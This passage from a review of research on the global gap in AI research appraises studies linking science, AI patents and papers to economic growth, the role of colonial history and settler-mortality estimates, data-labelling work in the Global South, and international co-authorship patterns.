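| Computer science | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.39 |
| Medicine | −0.26 | −0.58 | −0.26 |

Countries that concentrated on physics, materials science and chemistry in 1996 and 2000 grew faster afterwards, while those that concentrated on medicine grew more slowly. Jaffe and colleagues blame the financial crisis for the weaker results after 2005. They suggest that investment in basic science is a sign of rational decision-making in a country, and that such decision-making helps the economy in many ways.

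A simpler explanation is that a shared history may have led some countries both to publish many physics papers and to grow quickly. Jaffe and colleagues name nine countries that specialised heavily in materials science in 2000 and then grew by more than 30 per cent in five years. Eight of them (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Latvia, Belarus, Georgia and Moldova) are former Soviet republics, and the ninth is China. The Soviet Union left its republics with universities strong in physics and engineering and with economies that collapsed in the 1990s, so many had much lost ground to recover. In their notes on the fastest growers, Jaffe and colleagues attribute Azerbaijan's boom to oil and Kazakhstan's to fuels and minerals.

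In a check inspired by Granger, Jaffe and colleagues also compared changes in each subject's emphasis with growth in the same period and in the periods before and after. They concluded that neither basic science nor growth directly drives the other. The strongest of the 104 correlations was negative. Countries that shifted towards computer science between 1996 and 2000 tended to grow more slowly between 2001 and 2005. The p-value was 0.001, so a correlation this strong would arise by chance about once in a thousand tries, but the chance of at least one such result in 104 tries is about 10 per cent.

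The figures for computer science are a poor reason for a ministry to avoid the subject. Richer countries specialised in it more (the correlation with GDP per person was 0.59 in 2010), and rich economies tend to grow more slowly, so computer science would be associated with slow growth even if it did no economic harm. The data also predate most of modern machine learning. Jaffe and colleagues limit their conclusions to middle-income countries because they excluded countries with few papers, which removed all the poor ones.

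### Studies of AI and growth

A few studies come closer to AI, but none isolates the effect of machine learning papers on growth. Hung ran Granger tests on AI publications, but tested whether one country's share of the world's papers predicts another's, and did not include GDP. Using shares also makes the results harder to interpret, since a rise in China's share must lower another country's even if neither country influences the other.

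*Implications of AI innovation on economic growth* relates AI patents to growth in GDP per person, averaged over five years. In its simplest regression, the coefficient on the logarithm of AI patents per million people is 0.223, so doubling a country's AI patents is associated with growth about 0.15 percentage points higher. When the regression compares each country only with itself at other times, this difference is about 0.25 points. These are large effects for one technology, and AI patents may partly reflect a strong technology sector in general. Patents are also a poor proxy for papers in the Global South, where many countries publish research but have almost no patents.

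*Exploring the Impact of AI Research, Venture Capital Investment, and Adoption* (Wagan and Sidra, 2024) has the study design that comes closest to the question. It uses a regression to relate a country's productivity to its AI papers, the venture capital invested in AI, and how widely firms have adopted the technology. The regression includes *fixed effects*, which give each country its own starting level and so remove lasting differences such as geography or colonial history, but they cannot remove causes that change over time. If a new government improves universities and cuts bureaucracy in the same year, papers and productivity may rise together without either causing the other.

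### The gravity equation

Newton's law makes the attraction between two bodies grow with their masses and shrink with the distance between them. Economists use a similar equation for trade, with GDP in place of mass:

*flow(i, j) = G × GDP(i)^b₁ × GDP(j)^b₂ / distance(i, j)^c*

Here *i* and *j* are two countries and *G* is a constant. Taking logarithms turns the equation into an ordinary regression, with *b₁*, *b₂* and *c* as elasticities. Steinert (2025) applied the equation to AI for 2013 to 2022 in *Determinants of AI Collaborations, Patents, and Investments*, a master's thesis at the Nova School of Business and Economics. Steinert kept GDP and distance and added the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations score from 0 to 1 that combines income, education and life expectancy.

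| | Joint papers | Patent applications | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 176 | 66 | 106 |
| Coefficient on GDP | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Coefficient on the primary country's HDI | 2.16 | 1.68 | 3.10 |
| Share of variation explained | 54% | 57% | 30% |

Only the data on joint papers cover all 176 countries. In estimates from these data, doubling a country's GDP is associated with 57 per cent more joint papers with a given partner, and doubling the distance between them is associated with 14 per cent fewer (a coefficient of −0.22). Distance was more weakly associated with investment, with a coefficient of −0.08.

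Steinert concludes that development matters much more than economic size for joint research, since the HDI coefficient of 2.16 is far larger than the GDP coefficient of 0.65. But the two coefficients are in different units. Steinert interprets 2.16 as a 2.16 per cent increase in joint papers for a one-unit rise in HDI. If HDI enters the regression without a logarithm, as the thesis implies, a one-unit rise means going from the lowest possible score to the highest, and goes with almost nine times as many joint papers. A more realistic rise of 0.1 goes with about 24 per cent more joint papers, compared with 57 per cent for a doubling of GDP. Which effect is larger therefore depends on the size of the changes being compared.

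The primary country's HDI also seems to matter twice as much as its partner's, which has a coefficient of 1.10. Steinert recommends partnerships led by highly developed countries partly for this reason. But the original data listed each pair twice, as USA–China and China–USA, and Steinert deleted one of the entries. Calling one country primary is therefore arbitrary unless the remaining order reflects who led the research.

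The thesis's 14,077 observations are about 1,400 pairs of countries observed in each of ten years, not unique pairs as it states. The 176 countries could form 15,400 pairs, so more than 90 per cent are absent, presumably including many that never collaborated. The regression may explain how much countries collaborate once they have begun, but it explains little about why most pairs have not. It also omits shared language and colonial ties, which trade economists often include.

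Steinert's simpler totals are more informative about the gap. Over nine years, the number of joint AI papers grew about thirteenfold in Sub-Saharan Africa (33 per cent a year) and three-and-a-half-fold in North America (15 per cent a year). Private investment was far more unequal. Over the decade, AI companies in countries with low HDI received $19 million, while those in countries with very high HDI received $340 billion, 97 per cent of it from within the same group. In the thesis's figures for 2022, countries with very high HDI had 3,694 granted patents and the next group down, which includes China, had 36,682. This contradicts Steinert's claim that countries with very high HDI have most of the patents.

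### Why countries move into neighbouring topics

National income may influence how much a country publishes without determining its topics. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, examined how countries enter new topics. They collected 494,311 papers from 41 AI conferences and 139 journals and used a program to sort the words in titles and abstracts into 150 topics. They measured how close two topics were by how much their authors overlapped, so image processing and object recognition are close if many people write about both.

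To find each country's specialities, they used the same kind of ratio as Jaffe and colleagues:

*r(c, k) = topic k's share of country c's papers / topic k's share of the world's papers*

A country specialises in an AI topic if the topic's share of its AI papers, divided by the world average, is above 1. If 10 per cent of a country's AI papers are on robotics and the world average is 4 per cent, the ratio is 2.5. By this measure, the United States specialises in many topics, China mostly in computer vision and classical statistical methods, and Japan narrowly in robotics and manufacturing. As with AI's share of a country's research, a high ratio does not mean a large output. A country with two robotics papers out of 20 AI papers has the same ratio as one with 2,000 out of 20,000.

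Next, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much of a topic's neighbourhood a country already occupied, which they call density:

*η(c, k) = Σ e(c, k′) φ(k, k′) / Σ φ(k, k′)*

The sums run over the other topics *k′*. *φ* is the closeness of topics *k* and *k′*, and *e* is 1 if the country specialised in *k′* in the previous decade and 0 otherwise. Suppose object recognition has three neighbours, with closeness 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A country's density is 0.6 if it specialised only in the closest neighbour and 0.1 if it specialised only in the most distant.

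Zhou and colleagues compared the 1990s, the 2000s and 2010–2021, and found that topics that became specialities had much higher densities than topics that did not, so countries tended to move into subjects close to what they already did. If this is a general rule, a country with little AI research has few places to expand from, and an early lead may last even after money becomes available. The result also suggests that building on a nearby strength, such as statistics or remote sensing, would cost less than copying California.

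The evidence for the rule is somewhat circular because the map of topics uses authors from the whole period, including researchers who moved between topics while their country was gaining a speciality. If many Chinese researchers moved from image processing to object recognition, their moves would bring the two topics closer on the map, and China would then appear to have moved to a neighbouring topic. A map made only from earlier papers would allow a fairer test.

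Zhou and colleagues also found that papers close to a country's existing strengths were more likely to be among the 5 per cent most cited. Papers with a closeness score of 0.6 were about four times as likely to be in that group as papers with a score of 0.1. The analysis controlled for the number of authors, international and company partners, year and subfield, but not for country. Countries with many specialities, such as the United States, have high closeness scores for most topics, and American papers attract more citations for many other reasons. Some of the apparent benefit of building on local strengths may therefore come from working in the United States.

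The map's data run from 1990 to 2021, ending before ChatGPT appeared. Dong and colleagues found that nearly half of the language papers published since 2023 use a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A general-purpose model may make it easier for a small team to enter an unfamiliar topic, or it may make more topics depend on expensive computing. The map cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Whether research follows a language's economic weight

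Wealth can also steer research towards some people's needs and away from others'. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) tested whether the number of papers on a language depends more on how many people use it or on the size of their economy. They searched more than 60,000 papers for the names of languages. They estimated each language's GDP by dividing a country's GDP in proportion to the number of speakers. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3 per cent of Mexico's population, so they assigned the language 1.3 per cent of Mexico's GDP.

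Most languages had no papers, so Blasi and colleagues used a model with two parts, one for the excess of languages with no papers and one for the number of papers on the rest. In each part they tried GDP, the number of users, or neither, which made nine combinations. They scored each combination by how well it predicted languages left out of the calculation. The model with GDP in both parts scored best. Using the number of users in both parts scored 69.8 points worse, a difference of more than five standard errors, and using neither scored 437.1 points worse.

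The number of users is therefore a useful predictor, and GDP is a better one. The two overlap, because a language's GDP is its number of users multiplied by their average income. Blasi and colleagues thus show that average income adds information beyond the number of users. Their method probably overstates the income of many indigenous communities, whose members are often poorer than their fellow citizens.

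Blasi and colleagues counted 25 studies of translation from German into English and 33 in the other direction. Bengali has far more speakers than German, but they counted only two studies of translation from Bengali into English and none from English into Bengali. They also found that papers covering more languages do not get more citations, so researchers have little professional incentive to add Bengali to an experiment.

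A language's economic weight does not fully explain how many language models it has. According to *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many language models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Breton speakers would account for roughly $9 billion of GDP at France's average income, while Igbo speakers would account for about $36 billion even at the bottom of the lower-middle-income range. Breton probably benefits from French universities and European enthusiasm for minority languages. But some languages in rich countries have no models, including clusters in California and Queensland.

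These results concern research about a language, regardless of who does it. A paper on Swahili by a team in Pittsburgh would add to the totals for Swahili and the United States, but not to Kenya's.

### What country data cannot separate

A regression can control only for causes that someone has measured. Colonial institutions, for example, may have shaped both a country's present income and its universities. Controlling for income would then hide part of the institutions' effect, while omitting income would mix their effect with that of income. Similarly, if wealth produces papers by paying for research, a regression that holds research spending constant will make wealth look unimportant.

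Machine learning poses another problem for cross-country comparisons because its results spread easily across borders. A bank in Nairobi can use an algorithm from Toronto the day after it is published. If the algorithm raises productivity equally in Kenya and Canada, a comparison of the two countries will show no benefit from the research. Country data can show only the extra benefits of doing the research at home, such as trained staff, new companies and methods suited to local conditions.

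There are also too few years of data. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, took off around 2012, so a Granger test of its economic effects has about fourteen annual observations per country. With two years of lags, twelve remain to estimate five coefficients. Pooling many countries gives more observations, but it assumes that papers have the same effect in Rwanda as in Germany. China is the most important case of catching up, but it is only one case.

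## Historical and theoretical accounts of the gap's colonial roots

Colonial rule could be a cause of both low national income and small research systems, which would help explain why the two so often occur together. The argument depends on four linked claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What researchers should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Colonial governments took wealth out of their colonies and built few universities | Colonies that suffered more extraction are poorer today than otherwise similar ones |
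| New states began with few graduates and weak universities | Countries with fewer graduates at independence publish less today, even at the same income |
| Governments cut university budgets in the debt crises of the 1980s | Research stalled most in the countries that cut most |
| Universities came to depend on foreign money, journals and technology | Researchers rely on foreign partners, especially in the country that once ruled theirs |

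Economists have tested the claim about extraction at length, and bibliometric studies offer some evidence on dependence. The claims about independence and the 1980s rest mainly on the histories of individual countries. When Belgium left the Congo in 1960, the country had fewer than thirty university graduates. India became independent in 1947 with ninety-year-old universities in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras. Colonies therefore became independent with very different resources, and researchers could collect figures on these and compare them with research output today.

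In the 1980s, many African and Latin American governments could not repay their foreign loans. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund lent them more on condition that they cut public spending, and the Bank's economists argued that primary schools brought higher returns than universities. Paper counts show no general collapse in research output. Mishra and Wang found that low-income countries published 170 per cent more papers in the 1990s than in the 1980s. But these countries started from very few papers, and whole counting gives them full credit for joint papers led from abroad, so their universities may have decayed while the counts rose. It is debatable whether cuts made twenty years after independence are a colonial effect. Those who think they are argue that the debts arose in economies that colonial governments had built around exporting one or two raw materials.

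### Dependency theory

The economist Andre Gunder Frank gave the argument its best-known form in *Capitalism and Underdevelopment in Latin America* (1967). Frank argued that rich centres, which he called metropoles, had made their satellites poor by draining their profits through trade and investment. Many economists of the time thought instead that poor countries were at an early stage of the path rich countries had taken. If Frank was right, satellites should develop fastest when their ties to the centre are weakest. He thought Latin America confirmed this, because its industry had grown during the world wars and the depression of the 1930s.

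The Guyanese historian Walter Rodney made a similar case about Africa in *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972). He argued that colonial powers took labour and raw materials while largely keeping Africans out of banking, insurance, industry and large-scale trade. If he was right, the colonies lost both the money that could have paid for universities and the businesses that would have hired their graduates.

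Other scholars applied the idea to research. The Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji compared African science to the export of raw materials, because researchers in Africa collect data that institutions in Europe and America turn into theory. The Malaysian sociologist Syed Farid Alatas called the wider pattern *academic dependency*. In a 2003 essay, he listed six things that scholars in poorer countries depend on richer countries for: ideas, the journals and publishers that spread them, educational technology, research aid, investment in education, and demand for their own skills.

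Alatas was writing about the social sciences. In machine learning, dependence on journals is weaker because most important papers are free to read, but dependence on technology is stronger because almost everyone uses chips designed by a few companies. Dependence on ideas is visible in fairness research, where Shrestha and colleagues found that nearly half of the first authors worked in the United States.

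Researchers in rich countries can also depend on corporate funding. *Dependency, Data and Decolonisation* (Reddyhoff, 2022) cites a finding that large technology companies had directly funded 52 per cent of tenure-track computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Colonial rule is not a plausible explanation for that funding, so evidence that Ugandan researchers rely on Google's money does not by itself show that colonialism is the reason.

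### Decolonial writing on AI

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) brought this tradition into machine learning in *Decolonial AI*. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Their central term, *coloniality*, means patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They identify these patterns in five areas: automated decisions about people, low-paid data work, the testing of unfinished systems on vulnerable populations, the writing of AI rules, and development projects.

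The most specific example Mohamed and colleagues give is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They say it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection laws there were weaker than in Britain, and intended to use them later in British and American elections. The timing fits Nigeria better than Kenya, since the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election both took place in 2016. Weak laws are also enough to explain the company's choice, so showing a colonial cause would require evidence that the laws were weak because of colonial rule.

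The paper applies the same idea to a police algorithm in New Orleans and to a system that predicted which Māori children in New Zealand were at risk. It also describes technology companies as metropoles and ordinary consumers as their periphery. These comparisons may help engineers notice whom a system could harm, which is the paper's main purpose. But the concept covers New Orleans and every user of a search engine as well as Kenya, so it cannot explain why Kenya publishes so few machine learning papers. Mohamed and colleagues also warn that models of centre and periphery can reduce real lives to crude opposites such as "North and South".

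Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) deal more directly with research in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*. They argue that rich countries include the Global South mainly by hiring data labellers and opening satellite laboratories there, while decisions and profits stay in the North. Workers at Samasource, a data-labelling company with operations in Kenya, earned about $8 a day, and the company made $19 million in 2019. The paper presents this as a gap between wages and profits but does not establish whether the $19 million was profit or revenue.

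Their figures on laboratories are more useful, although one of their calculations is wrong. Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had 62 AI laboratories between them. Of these, 68 per cent were outside the United States, but 68 per cent of the staff were inside it. Chan and colleagues conclude that the average foreign laboratory had half as many staff as the average American one. In fact it had less than a quarter as many:

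*(32% of staff / 68% of laboratories) / (68% of staff / 32% of laboratories) ≈ 0.22*

Only four of the 62 were in Africa. A company that opens a laboratory in Accra may therefore add little to Ghana's research capacity, at least at first. The share of foreign laboratories is a poor measure of how much research companies do abroad.

These numbers show where companies placed their staff around 2020. To explain this distribution, Chan and colleagues cite Frank, Rodney and other historians, and call the North's advantages "inextricable" from colonial exploitation. They do not compare countries with different colonial histories. A company would avoid places with few computer science graduates even if those places had never been colonies.

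### A framework for joint projects

As evidence, Reddyhoff compares research spending and staffing in Britain and Uganda, a former British protectorate. Adjusted for local prices, Britain spent $43.8 billion a year on research and development, and Uganda spent $114.5 million. Britain had 4,227 researchers per million inhabitants, and Uganda had 27. Reddyhoff says colonialism caused these imbalances, but the figures describe only the present.

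Britain had roughly 65 million people at the time and Uganda 38 million, but Britain's total research spending was almost 400 times Uganda's, mostly because Uganda had so few researchers. Spending per researcher was much closer, at about $160,000 in Britain and $110,000 in Uganda. Adjusting these figures for prices makes Uganda's position look better than it was, since a laboratory in Kampala pays world prices for imported chips.

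The framework is a list of questions for joint projects: who sets the agenda, who provides the money, whether local researchers become authors, and whether the project can continue without its partners. Reddyhoff applies it to AirQo, a network of cheap air-pollution sensors in Kampala. More than 80 per cent of the team were Ugandan, and a Ugandan professor led the project, but its main grant came from Google. The case suggests that a project can depend on foreign money without giving up local leadership. Reddyhoff works at the University of Sheffield, which is a partner in AirQo, so this is partly a self-assessment.

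### Data work in four countries

Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) provide the fullest original evidence in this literature in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*. Between 2018 and 2023, they studied people who label images, transcribe recordings and check the output of AI systems.

| | Venezuela | Brazil | Madagascar | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 283 | 477 | 296 | 909 |
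| Interviews | 19 | 15 | 147 | 90 |
| Workers with degrees | over half | about as many as stopped at secondary school | three-quarters | two-fifths |
| Main location of clients | United States | North America and Europe | France | France |

Many of the Venezuelans had degrees in engineering or computing and worked full time on the platforms, because even very low pay in dollars was worth more than local wages. In Madagascar, small companies hired graduates to work on contracts for French technology firms. The French clients controlled the work closely and left few management jobs for local people. Workers could move from labelling images to moderating content, but seldom into anything more senior.

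This is good evidence that skilled people in poor countries do routine work for AI companies in rich ones, but weaker evidence that data work reduces research. The Malagasy graduates had few better jobs to choose from, and most might never have become researchers anyway. To measure an effect on research, someone would have to follow similar graduates who did and did not take such jobs.

Data work only partly follows old colonial ties. France once ruled Madagascar, and French companies now send it data work. But workers in Venezuela and Brazil, once colonies of Spain and Portugal, mainly serve clients in other countries, above all the United States. Casilli and colleagues acknowledge that today's flows of data work are "not straightforward reproductions" of old empires. Their Malagasy sample cannot show how strong the French link is, because they mostly investigated companies with French clients.

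The figures here also depend on which countries count as Southern. Chan and colleagues report that less than 2 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the oldest large platform for such tasks, come from the Global South, and then say that most are in the United States and India. Casilli and colleagues cite the same survey for an Indian share of 16 per cent, so the lower figure is possible only if India is not counted as part of the South.

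### Settler mortality and present income

Economic historians have tried to measure colonialism's lasting effects rather than infer them from resemblances between the colonial era and today. The most influential attempt is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), in which Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson examined whether the institutions that Europeans set up in their colonies still affect income today. The three shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics.

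Their theory holds that disease shaped the institutions Europeans built in their colonies. Where Europeans could live safely, as in New Zealand or Canada, they settled in large numbers and demanded secure property and limits on government power. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, they ruled from a distance and built states to extract wealth. From 1930 to 1940, for example, Britain kept £2.4 million in taxes from the copper mines of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, and gave the colony £136,000 in development grants. After independence, small local elites often found it profitable to keep these extractive institutions for themselves.

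Simply comparing institutions and income could not test this theory, because rich countries can afford better courts, and experts may rate a country's institutions more highly because they know it is rich. Acemoglu and colleagues needed an *instrument*, something that had changed institutions long ago but had no other effect on income today. They chose the death rate that European settlers would have faced, estimated mostly from records of soldiers and bishops between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries.

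The calculation has two stages. The first uses settler mortality to predict how well a country protected investors from expropriation between 1985 and 1995, on a scale from 0 to 10:

*protection = a + β × ln(settler mortality) + error*

The second relates income per person in 1995 to the predicted protection, leaving out whatever part of the actual score mortality does not predict:

*ln(income) = m + α × predicted protection + error*

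Across 64 former colonies, the estimated effect of log settler mortality on protection against expropriation (β) was −0.61, and the estimated effect of protection on log income (α) was 0.94. Settlers died at an estimated rate of about 15 per thousand a year in the United States and 280 in Uganda, a difference of 2.93 in natural logarithms. The first stage therefore predicts that Uganda will score 1.8 points lower on protection, and the second predicts that this difference will produce an income gap of a little over fivefold.

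The method works only if settler mortality affects present income through institutions alone. Malaria could also have made the local population poor, but Acemoglu and colleagues reply that adults who grew up with the diseases that killed settlers had usually acquired immunity. Local soldiers in the British army died at annual rates of 11 per thousand in Bengal and 13 per thousand in Madras, while British soldiers there died at rates of 70 to 170 per thousand.

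In the working-paper version of the article, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) estimated that institutions explained about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies. The study compares places that Europeans colonised in different ways. It does not compare them with countries that escaped colonial rule, so it cannot show how rich Uganda would have been without British rule.

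### The dispute over the death rates

The economist David Albouy checked the historical sources in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2008), a working paper that criticises an article with the same main title. He found that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. The other 36 were assigned rates from elsewhere. Uganda's rate of 280 came from a French military campaign in western Mali, on the other side of the continent. The rates for sixteen Latin American countries were based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' deaths.

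Albouy also objected to mixing death rates for soldiers in barracks with those for soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and died more often. Campaign rates were used more often in the original data for countries that are now poor. This could create a link between mortality and poverty even if the places had been equally healthy.

When he removed the borrowed rates and corrected Mali's, the link between mortality and institutions lost statistical significance once he controlled for factors such as latitude or climate. When he also allowed for campaigns and for rates taken from African labourers, it disappeared even without those controls. A weak first stage ruins the second, because the estimate of α is in effect a division:

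*α = (effect of mortality on income) / (effect of mortality on institutions)*

With the original figures, α is about −0.57 / −0.61, or 0.94. A true denominator of −0.1 would make α 5.7, and one of +0.1 would make it −5.7. Data consistent with a denominator of zero therefore cannot rule out any value of α.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) accept in their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, that some of the highest death rates were misleading. They cap all rates at 250 per thousand, which a leading nineteenth-century expert gave as the maximum for the unhealthiest places. With the cap, their results hold even in Albouy's sample of 28 countries. They say he discarded almost 60 per cent of their data despite good evidence of how dangerous Europeans thought those places were. They add that he classified campaigns inconsistently and that his results depend heavily on one country,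 Gambia, whose institutions had an unusually favourable score.

The cap is reasonable, because a prospective settler would hardly have distinguished between a death rate of 250 and one of 2,940, the original figure for Mali. It also removes much of the variation within Africa, where Albouy thinks the theory does worst. West Africa was clearly far deadlier than New Zealand, but the size of protection's effect on income is much less certain and varied even in the original article. One more point of protection raised income by about 80 per cent with the African countries left out, and by about 260 per cent with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand left out.

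Albouy's objection to including those four countries matters particularly for research. European settlers brought their languages, skills and scientific connections as well as property law, and they founded universities. Settler mortality could therefore affect present income through education, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that effect to property rights. Education would still be a way colonialism contributed to the research gap, however, so the data would support a colonial influence without showing which institution was responsible.

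### Whether former colonies still write with their former rulers

If dependence on the colonial powers outlasted their rule, researchers in former colonies should still often write papers with colleagues in those countries. In Central Africa in the 2000s, about 35 per cent of papers had a co-author in a former ruling country. France was the most frequent partner, at 32 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the United States. Argentina and Spain still have a similar tie two centuries after they separated. *Interpreting Bibliometric Data* reports that about 12 per cent of Argentina's papers have a Spanish co-author, and that more than a third of those involve no other country.

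*A spatial scientometric analysis of the publication output of cities worldwide* (2017) identified each city's most frequent foreign research partner, excluding the United States. Britain was the top partner for 28 per cent of cities worldwide, but in India more cities had Germany as their top partner than any other country. Because this method gives a small university town the same weight as Delhi, India as a whole may still have written more papers with Britain than with Germany.

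Europe's share of collaborations can also reflect its position as the nearest rich region and a large source of research grants. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) cites a finding that Europeans are the second most common partners of sub-Saharan African scholars, after others in the region, and attributes this to colonial ties. Europe's share in that finding is only 5.7 per cent, so it must rest on a very different definition from the Central African figures. A fairer test of colonial influence would be whether researchers in Senegal co-author more with France than with Germany, after allowing for the size of each country's research system.

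Dosso, Cassi and Mescheba (2023), in *Towards regional scientific integration in Africa?*, studied which African countries do research together. They found more joint papers between countries that shared an ethnic language or belonged to CAMES, a higher-education council set up mainly for French-speaking countries soon after independence. Countries also wrote more papers together when they had a European partner in common. Of 368,516 co-authored African papers, only 8.4 per cent involved authors in two or more African countries, though the number of such papers grew thirteenfold between 2002 and 2019. Dosso and colleagues say that colonial ties shaped the funding and organisation of most African research systems, which still depend heavily on European and American institutions.

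*A lasting connection* (Fry, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on research output, covering 46 sub-Saharan countries from 1976 to 2016. When a former colonial power produced more research, its former colonies tended to publish more too, and this relationship grew stronger over time. Research was growing almost everywhere in those decades, so the finding supports a colonial explanation only if the former ruler's output predicts an African country's output better than other rich countries' output does.

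Fry interprets the relationship partly as a spread of knowledge. This fits poorly with Frank's theory, in which ties to the centre hold the periphery back. The relationship was also stronger for more scientifically and economically developed countries. A link to Paris may help a laboratory in Dakar publish while leaving it dependent on Paris for money and research topics.

The evidence of dependence is stronger in the poorest countries. Dahdouh-Guebas et al. (2003) found that 70 per cent of papers on research done in the least developed countries had no co-author from a local institute. After surveying the papers' authors, they identified "neo-colonial science" as one cause. Times Higher Education's *Are research links with the developing world still a one-way street?* reports that about 15,000 of the 21,000 papers from these countries in 2018 had foreign partners. *Persistent Hierarchy in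 Contemporary International Collaboration* (2024) also traces the unequal division of work in joint papers to colonial science.

*Post-colonial Trade across European and non-European Colonizers* (Sosu and Standaert, 2026) also found that former colonies still trade more with their former rulers, including those outside Europe. Research ties may therefore be part of a general habit of dealing with familiar countries.

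### Language as a colonial legacy

According to CODESRIA Bulletin's *Beyond Tinkering* (2023), the colonial languages English, French and Portuguese are still the main or only languages of higher education in almost every African country. A student in Mali must usually study machine learning in French and then publish research in English.

This legacy does not affect all former colonies equally. *Globalisation of science in kilometres* (2011) measured the average distance between co-authors and concluded that a history of British rule made it easier to work with the many English-speaking countries. It found an exception in one English-speaking West African country, which collaborated over short distances and was not catching up. *International collaboration clusters in Africa* (2013) likewise argues that history, culture and language influence researchers' choice of partners.

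Shared language is partly an alternative to the colonial explanation and partly a component of it. Argentines may co-author papers with Spaniards because they share a language, but they share it because Spain colonised Argentina. The leading machine learning conferences work in English, so researchers in former British colonies may have an advantage over those in neighbouring former French or Portuguese colonies. That advantage would widen the gaps within the South but would not explain the gap between South and North.

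### Countries that do not fit

South Korea is the hardest case for a simple colonial explanation. Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and in the 1960s South Korea's income per person was still far below that of the United States. South Korea now has the third-largest number of authors at NeurIPS. Chan and colleagues credit a policy of replacing imports with domestic production, using subsidies, trade protection and heavy spending on education. They recommend a version of this policy for AI, with limits on foreign companies' profits from domestic projects.

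South Korea grew fastest while it had close ties to the centre, the opposite of what Frank expected. It exported heavily to the United States and received large amounts of American aid. A dependency theorist can reply that South Korea still supports the theory, because its government kept tight control over foreign capital. But North Korea had much weaker ties to rich economies, and it stayed poor. Both Koreas had the same colonial ruler, so the difference between them must come from what happened after 1945.

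Singapore, a former British colony, is now rich and has one of the highest numbers of AI researchers per person. Acemoglu and colleagues can account for this because they list Singapore and Hong Kong among the places where secure property rights date from colonial times. Hong Kong fits their reasoning about disease less well. They gave it a death rate of 14.9 per thousand, which Albouy traced to a British campaign near Beijing. British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285 per thousand. Good colonial institutions could evidently develop in a deadly place, perhaps because Britain wanted a trading port there.

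Ethiopia and Thailand pose the opposite problem. Ethiopia stayed independent except during the Italian occupation of 1936 to 1941, yet it remains very poor. Thailand was never a colony, and it too has little presence at the leading conferences. Vietnam, a former French colony that then went through decades of war, came 27th in the 2020 ranking that Chan and colleagues cite. That placed it above Thailand and every other country they counted in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, though they seem to have left out Singapore.

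Avoiding colonial rule did not guarantee wealth or strong universities in Thailand and Ethiopia. This does not refute the colonial argument, because poverty and weak universities can have several causes. Some writers reply that European power reached beyond formal colonies. From 1855, for example, treaties with Britain and other powers limited the taxes Thailand could charge on imports. Acemoglu and colleagues also define colonial experience as European influence in general, and they include Ethiopia in their sample. A broader definition, however, leaves fewer countries outside it for comparison.

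Size and current income explain some of the other exceptions. India, which was under British rule until 1947, publishes far more AI papers than expected from its GDP, while most of Latin America, independent since the 1820s, publishes far fewer. If colonial rule directly reduced research and its effects faded with time, Latin America should do better than India on this measure. India's large population gives it more students and universities than other economies of its size, and its government founded a national network of technical institutes soon after independence.

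Sub-Saharan Africa produces little AI research for its population, but not especially little for its GDP. Colonial history may therefore have held back its research mainly by keeping the region poor.

### The missing measurement for machine learning

None of these studies measures the effect of colonial history on machine learning output. Acemoglu and colleagues explain income, Fry covers all the sciences together, and work on decolonial AI offers cases and interpretations. Steinert's gravity equation is closer to the subject because it models joint AI papers, but it leaves out colonial ties.

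The existing results cannot simply be combined, as a rough calculation shows. The settler-mortality estimates imply a roughly fivefold income gap between the United States and Uganda. If research per person rose in proportion to income, the gap in papers per person would also be about fivefold. If it rose with the square of income, as it does in astronomy, the gap would be almost thirtyfold. The result depends on how steeply machine learning research rises with income, which nobody has reliably estimated, and on settler death rates that historians may never recover.

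Cameroon would allow a more direct test. Britain and France divided the former German colony after the First World War, and in 1961 the southern part of the British territory joined the formerly French part. Universities in the two regions now have the same national government but different colonial legacies in language and education. Comparing their machine learning papers, using fractional credit and adjusting for local income, would separate some of the colonial influence from the effect of present policy. There may be too few papers for a firm result, and the comparison would show only the difference between British and French rule, not the effect of colonial rule itself.

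## Co-authorship studies: does international collaboration narrow the gap?

Researchers in poorer countries often write papers with colleagues in richer ones. These partnerships could increase the number of papers a poorer country publishes, increase how often those papers are cited, or prepare its researchers to lead their own projects. The first two can happen without the third. For example, a hospital in Malawi that supplies X-rays to a team in Boston may appear on several well-cited papers even if nobody in Malawi learns to run a machine learning study.

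### China's papers with American partners

Mishra and Wang make the main case that collaboration works, using China as their example. In 2019, papers with American partners made up 15.7 per cent of China's AI output but 35.0 per cent of its saliency, the measure that predicts a paper's influence. The average joint paper therefore had nearly three times the saliency of China's other papers. The same papers made up 16.3 per cent of American output and 17.5 per cent of American saliency, so their average saliency was only slightly higher than that of American papers overall.

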